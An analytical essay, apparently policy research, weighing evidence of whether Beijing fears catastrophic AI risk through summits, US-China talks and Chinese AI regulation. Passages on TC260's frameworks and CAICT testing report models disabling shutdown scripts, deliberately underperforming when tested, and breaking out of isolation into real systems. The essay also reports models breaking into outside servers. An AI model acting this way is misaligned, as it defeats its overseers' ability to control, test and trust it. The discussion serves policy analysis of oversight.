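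The Seoul Blueprint is the best example. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* reproduces its nuclear clause, which repeats the key words of the 2022 Western promise and so covers more than the launch decision. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that China sent a delegation to the summit and attended the ministers' dialogue but didn't support the text. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted human control over the launch decision only. If Chinese officials had thought such wording was empty, they could have accepted either version.

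China may have objected to other clauses too, and it wasn't the only country to decline. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) notes that India and Israel also attended without signing. India has nuclear weapons and Israel almost certainly does. But France, Britain, Pakistan and the United States, all nuclear-armed, signed, so a country with nuclear weapons could accept the wording.

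Refusing to sign a text is slight evidence against concern about AI, even if it suggests good faith. A government that feared AI would presumably find audit trails and risk thresholds more attractive than one that didn't. If a concerned government would refuse a specific text with probability 0.6 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.7, a refusal lowers the estimated probability that the government is concerned from 40% to about 36%.

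A country may also refuse to sign a declaration for reasons unrelated to the duties in it. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which contained hardly any duties. Vice President J.D. Vance used the summit to attack European-style regulation, and refusing to sign suited that message.

### Rules written without China

China's explanation, as far as it has given one, concerns who makes the rules. Fox News (2024) reported that it was unclear why China and some 30 other countries had not agreed to the Blueprint. The Global Times (2024), a Party newspaper, reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for an "open, just and effective mechanism" for security governance. The newspaper also accused foreign media of hyping the disagreement. "Open" and "just" suggest a complaint about who takes part, though Mao didn't say what was wrong with the text.

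Beijing had taken this position before. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported from The Hague in 2023 that China recommended working through the United Nations, while the United States put forward its own framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) records that in March 2024 China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored an American resolution in the General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI, which covered testing and the reporting of misuse by third parties. That July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping other countries develop AI skills. The American resolution is the closest to a specific text from outside the Western-led summits, although General Assembly resolutions are not binding.

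China might have disliked the testing plans in the Seoul ministers' statement more than the risk thresholds. Ministers planned to share test data and write testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes or similar bodies, and China had no national institute in 2024. According to Geopolitechs, whose writer attended side events in Paris, the Chinese delegation saw the network of institutes as a Western attempt to standardise model testing without China. Some Chinese experts feared that their country would respond by building a rival system. Chinese institutions launched their own counterpart, CnAISDA, at the Paris summit.

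There are two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. China signed at Bletchley and The Hague, where it had little control over the drafting. And China doesn't always support resolutions at the United Nations: according to RSIS, it and every other nuclear-armed state voted against the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command or abstained. Still, a government could fear an AI catastrophe and refuse to let its rivals decide how to prevent one. The United States would probably react similarly to a Chinese proposal for testing American models.

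### China's own proposals

China's own proposals have so far been less demanding than the texts it turned down, which is evidence against the idea that it mainly objects to rules others have written.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It repeats that AI should stay under human control, and calls for testing according to levels of risk, measures to keep AI from terrorists and an international institution under the United Nations. It also objects to exclusive groups of countries that hold back other countries' AI development. The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. Most of its thirteen points concern subjects such as infrastructure, data, energy and help for poorer countries, but one on safety calls for risk assessment, testing, shared information about threats and emergency response. Neither document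 sets a threshold at which a developer would have to stop, or a deadline for any action. The Bletchley Declaration, which refers to catastrophic harm, describes the danger more bluntly than either document.

The largest of these projects is the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose launch coincided with Xi's Shanghai speech in July 2026. It needs offices, staff and diplomats' time, although there seems to be no clear public figure for its budget. Xi's time is also scarce. These are real commitments of resources, but they have little to do with safety and don't slow down any Chinese developer.

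In return Beijing gets influence and perhaps customers. In comments DigiChina collected from specialists, Kendra Schaefer described the organisation as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. Schaefer thought the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such organisations, which mostly did poorly, but wanted a broader range of countries to join. Johanna Costigan noted that a Chinese initiative on AI agents, released around the same time, has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". That principle will appeal to governments that dislike foreign rules, but it is hard to reconcile with common limits that every country would have to enforce.

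State media also use the proposals to draw a contrast with Washington. When the United States refused to sign in Paris, China Daily (2025) cited analysts who said Xi's 2023 initiative now had "greater relevance". A government with no fear of AI would want the influence, customers and good press just as much, so the second-motive problem is severe here. The likelihood ratio for the proposals should be at most 1.05.

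The new organisation could still become better evidence, because China founded it and can use it to accept specific duties that outsiders didn't write. If the organisation adopts risk thresholds or compulsory incident reports that apply to Chinese developers, China's objection to Western authorship will look sincere. If it offers only training courses and shared software, it will look more as if China avoids specific duties whoever drafts them.

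### How much a signature is worth

By the five tests, these signatures are weak evidence of concern. Signing has almost no downside for a government, and the downside is no greater for a government that is unconcerned about catastrophic risk. China could have signed just to improve its standing abroad, especially among the developing countries it is courting. The texts it signed also contain no deadlines or numbers, so there is hardly anything to check.

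The United States signed three texts in Seoul in May 2024 and refused to sign the next summit's statement, in Paris, nine months later, which shows how easily a government can reverse course. The Paris statement also does not include the proposals on risk thresholds that the ministers had hoped for. So even a Chinese signature on the more specific Seoul text might have committed Beijing to very little in practice.

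The rank of the officials China sends to summits is no better a guide to its concern about AI risk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) contrasts the vice minister at Bletchley with the vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, who went to Paris as Xi's special representative. China sent the more senior official to Paris even though that summit had less to do with safety. Good relations with France, or the chance to look cooperative compared with the Trump administration, would explain that choice better than fear of AI.

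Bletchley deserves slightly more weight than the rest because of its wording. In 2023, China signed a warning of catastrophic harm and control problems when its leaders seldom spoke of either. But 27 other countries and the European Union also signed, and staying out would have looked odd. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 seems fair, which raises an estimate of 40% to about 42%. The Hague, Paris and New Delhi each get 1.0. China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement might get 0.9, since that text described the dangers most precisely, but not much lower while an objection to Western institutes remains a plausible reason for the absence. The two military refusals are better evidence of how China guards its armed forces than of its view of frontier models, so a combined ratio of 0.95 is enough.

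These multiply to about 0.94, which would lower an estimate of 40% to between 38% and 39%. That change is too small to matter given how rough the numbers are.

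## Talks with the United States and the refusal to slow down

China and the United States held official talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024, then went more than two years without another round. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing there, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). By early September China still hadn't published an agenda for the new dialogue. Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that this left the United States to propose many of the topics.

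### Two accounts of the same talks

The dialogue resumed in September, when Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, in New York a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations.

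The leaders' summit that week produced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. They differ mainly in their name for the technology and in the timing of the next meeting, which Washington promised "by" November and Beijing "in" November.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
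|---|---|---|
| New York, September 2026 | Proposed a system for notifying each other of incidents | A first AI dialogue within the trade talks |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
| Plans for the November round | Testing before release, human judgment in command, alerts | Risks and benefits |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", and humans in military decisions | AI should always remain under human control |

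The two sides differed more over the purpose of the talks. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's plan to compare ways of testing models before release. China's official summary doesn't mention the plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account on social media, gave more detail after speaking to someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue in November will discuss") suggested that the two countries define "major risk" and decide which model behaviours count as serious loss of control. It also suggested rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and consequences for a government that failed to report. These ideas go further than anything either government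 has announced. If Beijing formally proposed them, that would be better evidence of concern than agreeing to an undefined channel, because an unconcerned government would have little reason to want such duties.

The leaders' remarks are harder to reconcile. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi may have told Trump in private that China didn't want new limits, or Trump may have attributed his own view to Xi.

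After the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the agreement doesn't restrict either country. Bessent's claim the next day about military decisions was more specific, but Beijing hasn't confirmed it.

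It is unclear whether the November round took place. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks (Sing Tao Daily, 2026), so the two governments may count their talks there as the round. But on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"; Abiri, 2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month, and neither government appears to have announced that it happened. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of a new trade board within six days, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

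There is also no known public report that either side has used the incident channel. It may not be working yet, since Bessent was still saying in November that the two countries were setting it up. The two governments could also use it without telling anyone.

### What a first report would reveal

Beijing gives up little by attending the talks and could benefit from them. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, and discussing AI alongside trade makes it easier to exchange concessions between the two. The talks may also yield intelligence. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

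China kept talking after the United States announced tighter chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit. In 2024, by contrast, it had suspended nuclear talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. But Xi had reason enough to meet Trump, whatever he thought about AI, because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Telling Washington that a Chinese model had escaped control would be much harder. The disclosure could embarrass a leading developer, drive away foreign customers, reveal what the model can do, and give American officials an argument for more sanctions. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent was already calling Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers use them, according to AsiaOne.

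Even so, an unconcerned government might report an incident it expected Washington to discover anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that Beijing loses 6 if it reports an incident and 10 if it hides one and Washington finds out. A report also helps American developers avoid the same failure, which is worth 4 to a concerned government and 1 to an unconcerned one. The net loss from reporting is then 2 for a concerned government and 5 for an unconcerned one. The concerned government reports if the chance of discovery is above 20%, and the unconcerned one only if it is above 50%.

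A report would therefore be most informative if it disclosed an incident that Washington might have missed. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital, both types would probably report it, if only to avoid retaliation for what looked like an attack. If a model misbehaved inside a Chinese laboratory and nobody outside noticed, both might stay silent. An agent that had copied itself to rented servers in a third country might fall between these two cases.

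Silence about incidents is hard to interpret for now, because the governments haven't said what they must report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, an American official could not tell from anything published so far whether to call Beijing.

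### What Beijing turned down

The strongest evidence against Chinese concern is that Beijing dismissed calls to slow down. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in his September essay and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". At the UN Security Council later that month, he proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

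A country that is behind in AI has a strong reason to refuse a slowdown, so China's leaders might refuse one even if they thought AI might kill everyone. The next table compares three kinds of slowdown with a race in which neither country slows. The figures are invented, based on the assumption that China trails and expects to narrow the gap if the race continues.

| Who slows down | Effect on China's position | Safety benefit if concerned | Safety benefit if unconcerned | Total if concerned | Total if unconcerned |
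|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States | +6 | +3 | +1 | +9 | +7 |
| Both countries | −5 | +4 | +1 | −1 | −4 |
| Only China | −8 | +1 | 0 | −7 | −8 |

Whether or not China's leaders were worried about catastrophic AI risk, they would welcome an American slowdown and refuse a joint one, because a joint freeze would preserve the American lead. They would also refuse to slow down alone. A trailing country can call for restraint by everyone while giving up little, since limits on the most capable models would affect the leader first. So China's general appeals for caution provide about as little evidence of how worried it is as its refusal to slow down does.

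The refusal would be stronger evidence about Beijing's level of concern if a freeze set China back less. If the loss of position were 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the pause was shorter, a concerned government would gain 1 on net and an unconcerned one would lose 2, so only the concerned government would accept. If China had almost caught up, so that the loss was below 1, both would accept, and a refusal would be hard to explain unless Beijing distrusted the United States or cared even less about the danger than the example assumes. Xiao describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come to American models. Beijing's reasons for refusing a freeze become less convincing as the gap narrows.

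Distrust could still prevent an agreement. Suppose the loss of position is 3, but China would end up 7 behind if the United States secretly carried on. A concerned government would then accept only if it thought the chance of American cheating was below one in eight.

China may not expect to catch up. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and if Beijing agrees, it may expect the gap to widen. A freeze would then leave China better off than no freeze, so refusing one would be stronger evidence that it isn't worried. But Amodei had paired the slowdown with tighter chip controls, so accepting his whole proposal would have left China further behind in hardware. Zhuang's finding that officials objected mostly to how Amodei treated China also suggests that they were rejecting the proposal as a whole rather than a slowdown in itself.

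The Chinese government was also replying to the head of a company. The American government had not offered to slow down, and Trump said that month that "whoever wins with AI wins". Because the American government also opposed the proposal, Xi never had to choose between a joint slowdown and a continued race, and dismissing the proposal was itself cheap talk.

People who fear AI often keep building it. In September a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%, yet American executives who warned of catastrophe said competition with China forced them to continue. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had slowed its own development. Competition therefore doesn't rule out all restraint, although a company in the lead has more room to slow down than one that is behind.

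Suppose a concerned Chinese government would refuse a slowdown on these terms with probability 0.85 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.97. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.88, so a refusal lowers an initial 40% estimate that the government is concerned to about 37%. The refusal is evidence against concern, but much weaker evidence than it first seems.

The table applies the five tests to the talks, the refusal, and a report that, as far as outsiders know, Beijing hasn't yet made.

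| Test | Joining the talks and agreeing to a channel | Refusing to slow down | Reporting a Chinese incident that Washington might have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cost? | Officials' time and some exposure of weaknesses | Almost nothing, since Washington had made no offer | Customers, secrecy and bargaining power |
| Does the cost differ by type? | Barely | Slightly; a concerned government gives up more safety | Yes, because a concerned government values the warning more |
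| What other motives explain it? | Trade, chips, intelligence, standing abroad | Catching up, anger over chip controls | Fear of discovery, goodwill |
| Can outsiders check it? | The meetings, but not what officials say in them | The words, but not private views | Washington can, at least in part |
| How easily can Beijing reverse it? | Very easily | Easily, if a better offer comes | It can't withdraw the information |
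| Suggested likelihood ratio | 1.1 | 0.88 | 3 |

A likelihood ratio of 3 would raise an estimate of 40% to 67%. The ratio should be lower if Beijing reported only a trivial incident, or one the press had already covered.

### American signals seen from Beijing

Chinese analysts, in turn, can't observe what American companies and officials really fear. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua CISS, makes this case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong accepts that advanced models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks, but argues that American institutions set most of the standards for judging those risks and American companies build the products being judged. In Dong's view, terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" now also protect favoured companies and make export controls look respectable.

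Dong's main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026 to selected institutions before offering it more widely. Dong thinks the choice of institutions followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. The restricted release is another case of the second-motive problem, because a company worried about the model's hacking abilities would restrict it, but so would one that wanted prestige or hoped to keep the model from competitors. The choice of institutions doesn't reveal which motive Anthropic had, since even a company that cared only about safety would hesitate to give a hacking tool to organisations in a rival state.

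Relative position also has the opposite effect for American companies. A joint freeze would preserve the American lead, so an American company could gain from proposing one even if it had no fear of AI. So to a reader in Beijing, Amodei's call for a joint slowdown is weak evidence that he is concerned. Anthropic would give stronger evidence by slowing down before Chinese companies promised anything, because it would give up some of the lead.

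Other countries share the suspicion. At the Security Council, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of China's new AI organisation, so it has its own reasons to say this. Dong's essay also serves China's campaign against export controls, but Dong's motives don't determine whether the argument is sound.

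Dong also applies the argument to China, acknowledging that a safety pledge without outside verification does little to reassure Washington. Dong proposes that verification come before trust. Third parties would run tests that others could repeat, and developers would keep tamper-evident records of which model they ran and what it did. Developers could use cryptography to prove some of this to outsiders without revealing a model's parameters. Dong concedes that the methods are immature and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. If Beijing adopted the proposal, Chinese models would have to pass the same tests, and foreigners would see when they failed.

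## Domestic rules that constrain Chinese firms

Chinese developers must already test a chatbot before offering it to the public in China. They must also register it, label its output and answer to a regulator that can take it offline. Firms spend money and time on compliance, which makes these rules harder to dismiss than a summit declaration. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, calls the rules "burdensome" and thinks American lawmakers can no longer use China as an excuse for doing nothing. But the rules are evidence that Beijing fears a catastrophe only if their purpose is to prevent one.

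### What a firm must do

China's binding rules on AI come mainly from four texts.

| Rule | In force since | Main duty | Time involved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | March 2022 | Give the CAC details of the algorithm and a self-assessment | Firms file within 10 working days of launch; the CAC then has 30 | Warning, suspension, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and file the model | Often months | Suspension, and penalties under other laws |
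| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Put visible labels on AI content and hidden ones in the file data | Firms had almost six months to prepare | Penalties under other laws |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments | January 2026 | Mostly existing duties, such as removing banned content | Continuous | Fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), closure |

Algorithm filing is a notification, since a firm can file after launch. It applies to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", as ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* translates the phrase. A chatbot that millions of people ask about the news clearly qualifies, but a specialised protein-design tool might not, even though it could be more useful to someone making a pathogen.

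The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued jointly with six other agencies, go further. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services of the same kind, and in practice firms wait for the CAC's approval before a full public launch. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, although part of that wait was for the measures to take effect. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou developer whose model had failed its first review for unclear reasons. It passed the second time, but the process took months.

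Such delays hurt firms because a leading model can be out of date within six months. But they haven't kept many firms out of the market. The CAC reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or about 20 a month. By the end of March 2025 the total was 346.

The regulators also softened the measures before issuing them. Their April 2023 draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan and gave firms three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content. They dropped both from the final text and exempted research and internal use that doesn't reach the public in China. So the government was willing to give up some control for growth, even over content, the subject it cares about most.

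The labelling rules are meant to tell people when a text or video was made by AI, and they require platforms to check the hidden data in uploaded files. This helps against fraud and rumours but would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a server.

The amended Cybersecurity Law has an article on AI for the first time. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but gives developers no specific new duty. The larger change is to the fines. A company that fails to remove banned content now faces up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases, up from 500,000. Even so, a large developer has more to fear from a suspension. A firm with annual revenue of a billion yuan takes in about 2.7 million yuan a day, so four days offline would cost it more than the highest fine.

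Most of the enforcement that regulators have publicised concerns content. In 2024, Chongqing officials gave a local AI writing website a warning and suspended its text generation for 15 days because it had produced banned material. In June 2025, the CAC reported that officials had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal content in the first phase of a national campaign against AI misuse. The targets included face-swapping and voice-cloning tools.

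The pre-release assessment has two gaps that matter for catastrophic risk. Because of the research exemption, it doesn't cover a model that a firm is still testing in house. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and the interim measures would not have required a Chinese developer to assess its model before running the same test. The assessment also works poorly for open-weight models, because the CAC can check a firm's chatbot, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. TC260 concedes in its latest framework that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that developers can't repair every copy.

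### What the pre-release tests ask

Firms preparing for the assessment test their models against a list of risks in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says this document sets a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17. China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) later issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and, according to ChinaTalk, largely repeats the TC260 document.

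The new standard has a higher status but is still only "recommended". CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, which introduces an English translation of the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are. A firm that ignored the standard would have to convince the CAC some other way that its model was safe, so most firms have good reason to follow it.

The 2024 document sorts the 31 risks under five headings. The required bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 for each risk under the first two headings and at least 20 for each risk under the other three. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the firm can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

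| Heading | Risks | Minimum questions | Share of a 2,000-question bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 400 | 20% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Harm to other people's rights | 7 | 140 | 7% |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 | 40 | 2% |
| The firm's choice among these | – | 870 | 43.5% |

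The first heading covers subversion, damage to national security or the country's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false information, and anything else the law bans. In the smallest permitted question bank, this heading could account for 20% to 63.5% of the questions, depending on how many of its spare questions the firm assigns to it. If it received half of them, its share would be about 42%. The first three risks, which are the most plainly political, require at least 150 questions, or 7.5% of that bank.

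None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons misuse, cyberattacks or AI systems that act against instructions. An assessor could classify a question about making nerve gas as terrorism, or put it in the catch-all category for other banned content, but firms don't have to write any questions about weapons. If a firm wrote only the minimum number of questions for those two risks and made all of them about weapons, they would make up 5% of the question bank.

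The refusal tests are a better guide to what regulators worry about. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. TC260 did not include a similar pair of tests for biology, although the design would work well there, since a useful model should help with vaccines and refuse to help with weapons.

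The list's origins explain part of this. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* compared an earlier draft with China's existing rules on online content and found that the prohibitions generally matched. TC260 seems to have adapted a censorship list that internet companies already knew. The committee did add a warning to the 2024 document that people might use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but without any test questions or pass mark.

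### How loss of control grew in the frameworks

The non-binding texts give catastrophic risk far more space. TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and loss of control has become more prominent each time.

| Version | Where loss of control appears | What TC260 describes | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | One sentence, last in the list of ethical risks | A future AI that gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | Mainly general ones, such as filtering training data and checking outputs |
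| 2.0 (2025) | A longer risk passage, a new principle and an appendix | The same, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Circuit breakers, one-click control, human final say |
| 3.0 (2026) | The preface, the principles, the risks of models and agents, and an appendix on agents | Models that have already evaded control in tests, and AI that speeds up its own progress | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response; a risk-management framework for agents |

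TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) listed loss of control as a distant possibility, after discrimination and changes to the social order. The committee was more practical about weapons, warning that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and asking developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training.

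The second version turned some of these warnings into engineering advice. Geopolitechs compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life. The second version also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

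By the third version, TC260 had moved the subject from ethics to the ordinary faults of models. A boxed passage describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of isolation and into real systems. TC260 draws these cases from industry reports and doesn't name the developers. It also warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may form the intention to attack a network and, in severe cases, cause large security incidents without warning. The appendix on managing agent risks fills nine pages in the Chinese text.

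The framework's opening principle has changed too. In 2024 TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The 2026 version adds risks to human survival and development.

The second and third versions each came out in Chinese and English at the same time. Thorbecke thinks the third was "clearly aimed for Western audiences" because of its English text, but Sheehan and Singer judged that the second was meant mainly for Chinese readers.

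A more serious objection is that the examples came from the news. Any competent standards committee would have mentioned models breaking out of tests and into other companies' servers once that had happened, whatever the Politburo believed. This objection is weaker for the first two versions. In 2024, TC260 wrote about AI seizing control from people. Such behaviour was mostly hypothetical then, and Xi's public remark about loss of control came almost two years later.

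Firms don't have to follow any of the three versions of the framework. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng says regulators may still use the third version as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. That would give the framework some force without a new law, but outsiders would struggle to tell when an official had applied it.

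### Agents and the missing AI law

In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These would be useful safeguards against an agent that exceeded its instructions. But under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws and formal regulations can create penalties, so a regulator would have to rely on a rule outside the guidelines to punish a careless developer.

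A general AI law could close that gap, but China has been slow to write one. The cabinet's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan did not. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported.

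The phrase "whole life cycle" in that announcement could mean extending the rules to training and internal testing, which the interim measures exempt, or just adding more checks on data and content. The announcement is a slightly stronger signal because the planning agency's main job is economic growth. But it is only a statement of intent, and the cabinet has already let one draft lapse.

### Whose fear the firms are paying for

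A sceptic can accept that the binding rules are costly and still conclude that they show only a fear of losing political control. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary drivers. This is an unusually clear case of the second-motive problem, because censorship alone is enough to explain the filings and question banks.

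The rules also cost Beijing less than they cost firms. A developer has to pay for staff and tests and wait for months, while the government loses only the growth that those delays prevent. Regulators relaxed the draft in 2023 when they thought that loss was too large.

Hopeful observers reply that the censorship system could also be used to address catastrophic risks. The CAC knows who offers the main public models, has a procedure for testing them and can withhold approval. TC260 could add weapons or cyberattacks to the list of 31 risks without a new law. In a commentary for Yicai, Zheng Youde says China could share its experience with model filing, testing and labelling, among other things, if it worked with the United States on loss of control. But Zheng says the United States has the technical base in frontier testing, alignment and safety controls, which are the skills such work would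 need most.

This testing system would suit some risks better than others. Refusal tests would work fairly well for weapons misuse, because an assessor can ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions and see whether it refuses. They would be of little use for autonomous behaviour, because a model could answer all 2,000 questions correctly and still escape. Testing whether an agent will escape means giving it tools and a long task on isolated servers, then watching what it does.

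Some of the people involved acknowledge these limits. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state television in September 2026 that China urgently needed routine professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. These tests are more basic than tests for escape or deception.

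Hu Naying, a deputy director of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, went further in an October Xinhua article. CAICT had tried to reproduce recent incidents and found that, under certain conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu wrote that China's methods for evaluating high-risk autonomous abilities, the research stage and models already in use still needed improvement. Checking only an agent's final answer may miss what it did along the way, and a single test before launch can't cover later updates or new tools. Hu recommended independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and retesting whenever a model gets a major update or wider permissions.

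Hu's article supports both readings. It confirms that the tests a sceptic would ask for are still immature, more than two years after TC260 first described loss of control, but it also shows a state institute running such tests and asking for more. CAICT rated loss of control a medium-low priority in November 2025, so its staff seem to have become more worried within a year. However, Hu also cautioned that the incidents do not prove AI is generally out of control.

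Too little time has passed since 2024 to prove that Chinese regulators are indifferent to catastrophic risk. TC260 issued its test requirements for generative AI in February 2024, and the national standard based on them took effect 20 months later. Loss of control is harder to test for, so a sincere regulator could still be working on it. If the next revision of the standard has nothing on weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous behaviour, lack of time will be a much weaker explanation.

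The two readings make different predictions about a model that is politically harmless but otherwise dangerous. Suppose a Chinese model passes every content test but gives useful help with a pathogen, or escapes from a test environment. Regulators who care only about censorship would let the firm release it. If regulators blocked the release, protecting the Party from criticism couldn't be their reason. Blocking a model that failed only a hacking test would be less informative, because a government might do that just to protect its own infrastructure.

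### Has a dangerous model been held back?

The delays and suspensions described above all concern content or general compliance, and in none did regulators stop a frontier model because it might cause a catastrophe. The CAC publishes lists of services that have passed and doesn't routinely explain why others haven't, so it could have quietly refused a model over weapons risks. An official could also have phoned a developer and asked it to wait. Firms that depend on the CAC's goodwill would have little reason to disclose either.

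Under these rules, though, officials are unlikely to refuse a model because of dangerous abilities, since the tests don't require firms to look for them. Officials also have less leverage over models still in the laboratory and models whose weights are already public, which might be the ones that worry them most.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government concerned about catastrophic AI risk would have a 20% chance of having held back a model for that reason by now, and an unconcerned government a 4% chance. Suppose also that only half of such cases would become public. If the initial estimate that the government is concerned is 40%, a public case would raise it to about 77%, while the lack of one would lower it only to about 38%.

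### The five tests for each layer

| Test | Binding rules | Frameworks and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cost? | Months of delay, testing staff, fines and suspensions for firms; some lost growth for the state | Officials' and experts' time; little for firms unless regulators enforce the advice |
| Does the cost differ by type? | Barely, because censors want the rules whether or not leaders fear a catastrophe | Slightly, since an unconcerned government would be less keen to have officials act on the advice |
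| What other motives explain it? | Political control, privacy, fraud prevention | Diplomacy, influence over standards, ordinary cybersecurity |
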